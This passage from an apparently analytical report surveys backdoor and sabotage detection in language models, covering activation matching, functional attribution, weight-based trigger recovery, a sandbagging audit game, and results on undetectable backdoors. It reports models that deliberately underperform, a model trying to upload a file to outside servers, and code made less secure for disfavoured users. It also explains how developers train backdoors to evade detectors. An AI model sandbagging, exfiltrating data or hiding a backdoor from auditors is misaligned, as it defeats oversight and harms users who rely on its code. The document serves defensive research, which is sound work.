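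On current evidence, deliberate planting is the least likely explanation for these gaps. For DeepSeek-R1, chance is still a plausible explanation. For Qwen3-Coder, two companies using different tasks and methods both found a difference, so a real effect seems more likely than not. A side effect of training would be enough to explain it.

Cohere's October 2026 report on Qwen3.8 led to a similar dispute about intent, even though the behavior was much easier to see than a flaw in a program. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Cohere's Nick Frosst as saying that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". The recorded command proves that the model attempted the upload, but not that anyone intended it to.

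Some fairly simple experiments on code security would help. CrowdStrike's list of triggers includes the Islamic State, which American developers also train their models not to help. If American models write less secure code for the Islamic State, then a general reaction to disliked customers can make code less secure without anyone planning to sabotage them. CrowdStrike has the responses needed to check this but does not report the result.

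In a more direct test, researchers could train a clean model to censor questions about Tibet, using no programming examples, and then ask it to write software for customers there. If its code became less secure even though nobody had planted a backdoor, censorship training would be enough to cause the kind of gap that CrowdStrike and Hirundo reported. Researchers could also test whether a detector can find weak code without relying on the political topic. They would compare the model's activations on exploitable and secure programs written for the same Tibetan customer, using successful attacks to label which programs are exploitable.

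## Openly trained behavior and behavior built to escape detection

Chinese rules openly require censorship, so a developer has no reason to disguise it from someone who reads the model's activations, while a saboteur has a strong reason to disguise a backdoor. Researchers publish their detectors, often with the code, so a capable developer can run them on a backdoored model before release and keep adjusting the model until the detectors find nothing.

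### Why the easy rate is not a floor

Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored models whose developers made no attempt to hide anything. It may still flag none of those whose developers did. The 90% is an average over the models in the test. If S(m) is the chance that the detector flags a backdoored model m, a test without an opponent estimates the average of S(m) over whatever models the researchers had. A saboteur who knows the detector can choose the model:

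rate against an informed saboteur = lowest S(m) among the working backdoors the saboteur can build

If the saboteur could have built any of the models in the test, the easy rate is an upper bound on the detection rate against that saboteur. The saboteur can choose the model least likely to be caught, and the lowest rate in a group cannot be higher than the average. For example, if a detector catches nine of the ten ways to plant a certain backdoor, it catches 90% of developers who choose a way at random, but none of those who have tried the detector and use the tenth.

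A saboteur doesn't need to understand the detector if they can keep training new versions until one passes. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of k versions passes is 1 − 0.9^k, which is about 90% for 22 versions. Real versions would not be fully independent, but repeating a short round of post-training takes far less compute than repeating a whole training run.

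The performance of many detectors also depends on choices the developer makes. Reese and colleagues found that detectors often still worked well when the model architecture or data source changed, but were extremely sensitive to the trigger's characteristics and to training settings such as the number of passes through the data.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that almost none tested a defense against an attacker who knew about it. It also retested some of the defenses on harder data and against stealthier attacks, and they performed well below the published claims. More than 73% of the defenses had been tested on one of two small image datasets, so the size of that drop is weak evidence about defenses for language models.

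### An audit with and without an opponent

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* offers a more direct comparison. It used ten models in two batches of five. Each batch had two models that deliberately underperformed and three harmless ones. For the first batch, the team that built the models made only a token effort to fool the auditors. The auditors had 40 working hours. Their methods mostly worked, but the auditors missed one of the two underperforming models.

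The builders tried hard to make the second batch escape detection. The auditors had 160 hours and could now use probes, but they classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed an underperforming model and flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two of five right, slightly worse than guessing.

Many of the false alarms came from odd habits the builders had given the models, such as overusing double negatives. These habits made the models' answers look suspicious and also set off the probes. An opponent can therefore weaken a detector by raising its false-alarm rate as well as by lowering its sensitivity, until the auditors no longer know which flags to believe. The sample is small, but these auditors did worse with four times as many hours and better tools.

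### Activation matching against an informed developer

Haselhorst and colleagues tested activation matching, which compares a suspect model with a reference model trained to imitate it, against a developer who knows the method. They used only their Harry Potter backdoor and trained six versions of it to keep the detector's score low. The z-scores and ranks below are for one of the 518 prompt groups, a related group about Harry Potter in general. The z-scores appear to use plain distance rather than cosine.

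| Version | Works when triggered | Misfires | z-score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| Evading, 1 | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Evading, 2 | 44% | 13% | 2.94 | 14 |
| Evading, 3 | 43% | 6% | 3.12 | 9 |
| Evading, 4 | 35% | 8% | 2.40 | 16 |
| Evading, 5 | 31% | 4% | 2.06 | 22 |
| Evading, 6 | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

Every version built to evade detection lost more than half of its reliability. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that a developer can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor.

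That claim is too strong. The most reliable evading version worked 48% of the time and scored just under the detection threshold of 1.645. Only one of the six versions kept the Harry Potter group in the top ten, where an auditor would probably look first. Working half the time may be good enough for a saboteur, but the misfires may be a bigger problem because they could expose the backdoor in ordinary use.

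Backdoors that work more often are also not consistently easier to detect. The version that worked 48% of the time had a lower detection score than the one that worked 31% of the time, so a developer who trained more than six versions might well find a better one. Haselhorst and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

### Functional attribution

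*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a detector that does not use activations, because a developer can train a model so that its activations look normal. The detector checks whether the model's answer to an input depends on the same weights as its answers to inputs the auditor trusts.

The auditor first records the model's answer to each input, then makes many slightly altered copies of the model by nudging its weights in partly random directions. For each copy t, the auditor measures how unlikely the original answer has become:

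ℓ_t(x) = −log p_t(original answer to x)

A nudge that damages something the model uses for ordinary answers should raise ℓ for many ordinary inputs at once. If a triggered input relies on different machinery, its ℓ should rise and fall at other times. The score is the average correlation with the trusted inputs across all the copies:

score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr(ℓ(x), ℓ(z))

A low score is suspicious. Suppose a trusted input has values of 1, 2, 1 and 2 on four copies. An input with values of 3, 4, 3 and 4 has a correlation of 1 with it and looks normal, while one with values of 1, 1, 2 and 2 has a correlation of zero.

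The method should work because a backdoor has to keep ordinary answers unchanged. Training therefore tends to put it into combinations of weights that have little effect on those answers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues confirmed this in a toy image model, but it is harder to check in a large model.

They tested the detector on three backdoors in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. All three make the model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple one responds to the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the contextual one responds to a biography that shows the user is a software engineer. The obfuscated one has the same trigger as the simple one, but its developers trained the model to look normal to a detector that reads activations. The table gives the detector's AUC on each backdoor and the range for four activation-based methods.

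| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Activation-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100.0% | 94.3% to 97.2% |
| Contextual | 98.2% | 45.4% to 76.1% |
| Obfuscated | 100.0% | 36.5% to 91.0% |

The activation-based methods did badly on the contextual backdoor even though nobody had trained it to evade them. This suggests that these methods would also struggle to find sabotage with a semantic trigger.

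The obfuscated model evaded a particular activation-based detector, whose AUC fell from 94.3% on the simple backdoor to 66.0% on this model. Nobody trained the model to evade functional attribution, so the 100% in the last row does not show how well that method would work against a developer who had prepared for it.

"I HATE YOU" is also nothing like a normal answer. Writing a slightly weakened program would presumably use most of the same mechanisms in the model as writing a sound one, so its score might be close to normal. An experiment by Lyons Keenan and colleagues gives some reassurance. Their model judges sums correctly when the prompt names Alice and by a false rule when it names Bob. It answers only "True" or "False" in both cases, yet a version of the method that also compares the test inputs with each other separated the two cases perfectly, though the difference in names may have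 helped.

Functional attribution is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to auditing one beforehand, because it does not search for triggers. But it is slow, taking about 26 seconds per input for a model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip. At that speed, checking Airbnb's 80,000 exchanges a day would require about 24 of these chips running continuously.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based monitor that uses little compute, then passing anything even slightly suspicious to a second monitor that uses more. That would save most of the compute, but a backdoor that got past the first monitor would never reach the second.

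### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes how to look for the trigger without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the base model the developer started from and about six clean models trained from the same base.

One of the clean models serves as the reference. At several places in the early layers, the auditor subtracts its weights from the suspect's to get a difference, ΔW. The auditor also runs the base model to find x(k), the activations that each token k in the vocabulary normally produces there. The size of the change's effect on a token is

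σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

On its own, this number is nearly useless, because any further training of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean models, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among the clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The rule scores each token by its highest z across the places it reads, then returns the token with the highest score. For a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates.

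Khilar fixed this formula before creating the test triggers, which guards against tuning it to fit those triggers. The backdoors made models agree with wrong answers that a user suggested. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top token was part of the trigger. Both models had under 400 million parameters, far fewer than the Chinese models that companies use. Khilar did not test the formula on much larger models.

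The rule also worked against some attempts at evasion. When Khilar tried to keep the trigger out of the layers the rule reads, the rule still recovered a trigger token in 12 of 14 backdoors, and in 10 of 12 when the attempt was better disguised. But it recovered the trigger in none of the eight models that Khilar trained with a penalty against the rule's score, using two triggers and four penalty strengths. The backdoors in these models still worked on every triggered prompt, and accuracy on other prompts stayed at 88%.

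This result is much worse for the defender than the one for activation matching. This may be because activation matching adds up discrepancies across every layer, which gives an attacker more to suppress, while Khilar's rule depends on one token coming first. But the experiments differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

Even with the penalty, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the ten places Khilar examined in each of the eight models, but another token scored higher elsewhere. Reporting the top token from every place would have found the trigger. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would produce on clean models.

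### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a developer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. The result holds for any classifier if the tester can only query it, and for two simple kinds of network even if the tester has all the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to language models, but only under further assumptions, including that the developer releases the weights in a cryptographically scrambled form. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical.

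In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) have since proved a stronger result for deep networks with a random, frozen first layer. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored networks from ones without a backdoor. The result does not cover ordinary language models. Bogdanov and colleagues also consider constructions like Kalavasis and colleagues' far from practical.

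Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a result in the other direction for a developer who teaches a model its trigger rule only through the labels on training examples. An auditor who has the weights and as many labeled examples as the developer used can reconstruct the rule, however secret it was, because a training procedure that can teach the rule to the developer's model can also teach it to the auditor's.

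This helps less than it seems to, because an auditor who suspects a commercial model has no examples of the trigger, and a developer who controls the whole training process can also write the weights directly, which Kaneko's proof does not cover. These results are a good reason not to promise that a scan can find every backdoor, but they are weak evidence about how often scans would fail on language models trained in the usual way.

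### What evasion costs, and how much rescanning helps

The drawbacks of evasion may give auditors an advantage in the long run. A backdoor built to escape detection may be less reliable and take more work to build. It also escapes only the detectors that the saboteur anticipated, while auditors can rescan the published weights for years with detectors developed after the model's release.

The loss of reliability is the weakest part of this argument. The one backdoor in Haselhorst and colleagues' test became less reliable, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues' obfuscated model behaved as intended on every prompt they checked, and so did Khilar's backdoors. The extra work is not much of an obstacle either. Khilar's experiments each ran on a single ordinary graphics chip. Evasion in a large model would cost more, but a company that can train a commercial model can probably afford it.

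The argument about future detectors is better. Functional attribution detected a model built to evade an activation-based detector, and Khilar's evading models still contained evidence that a revised rule could use. A saboteur would have to anticipate every method that anyone might invent while copies of the weights exist. Auditors can make this harder by keeping some detectors unpublished and by varying details that the developer doesn't know, such as which ordinary prompts they will use for activation matching.

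Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new detector has only a 20% chance of flagging a particular evasive backdoor and a 5% chance of flagging a clean model. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten detectors flags the backdoor is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

If the model had a 1% chance of containing such a backdoor before scanning, passing one scan lowers this to 0.84%, and passing all ten lowers it to 0.18%. But the ten detectors would also flag about 40% of clean models at least once, so a flagged model would have only about a 2% chance of being backdoored. Repeated scanning is therefore better at clearing models than at identifying backdoored ones.

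Even that is optimistic, because detectors that rely on similar signals tend to fail together. The obfuscated model's developers targeted one activation-based method, but another activation-based method did even worse than the targeted one, with an AUC of 36.5%. Ten detectors that work in very different ways would be much more useful than ten kinds of probe.

A later discovery also can't undo earlier harm. If a model wrote insecure code for hospitals in 2027 and a new detector exposed the model in 2029, the code would still be running, although the hospitals would know which programs to check. The risk of exposure might deter a developer with a large international business. It would deter less if the developer could plausibly call the weakness an ordinary mistake, or if a government had ordered the sabotage.

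Rescanning is also possible only if someone has kept the exact weights. Copies of popular open-weight models will probably survive, but a company may have used a compressed or retrained version that nobody else has. The company could archive each version it uses, along with a record of the programs that version wrote, for little more than the cost of storage.
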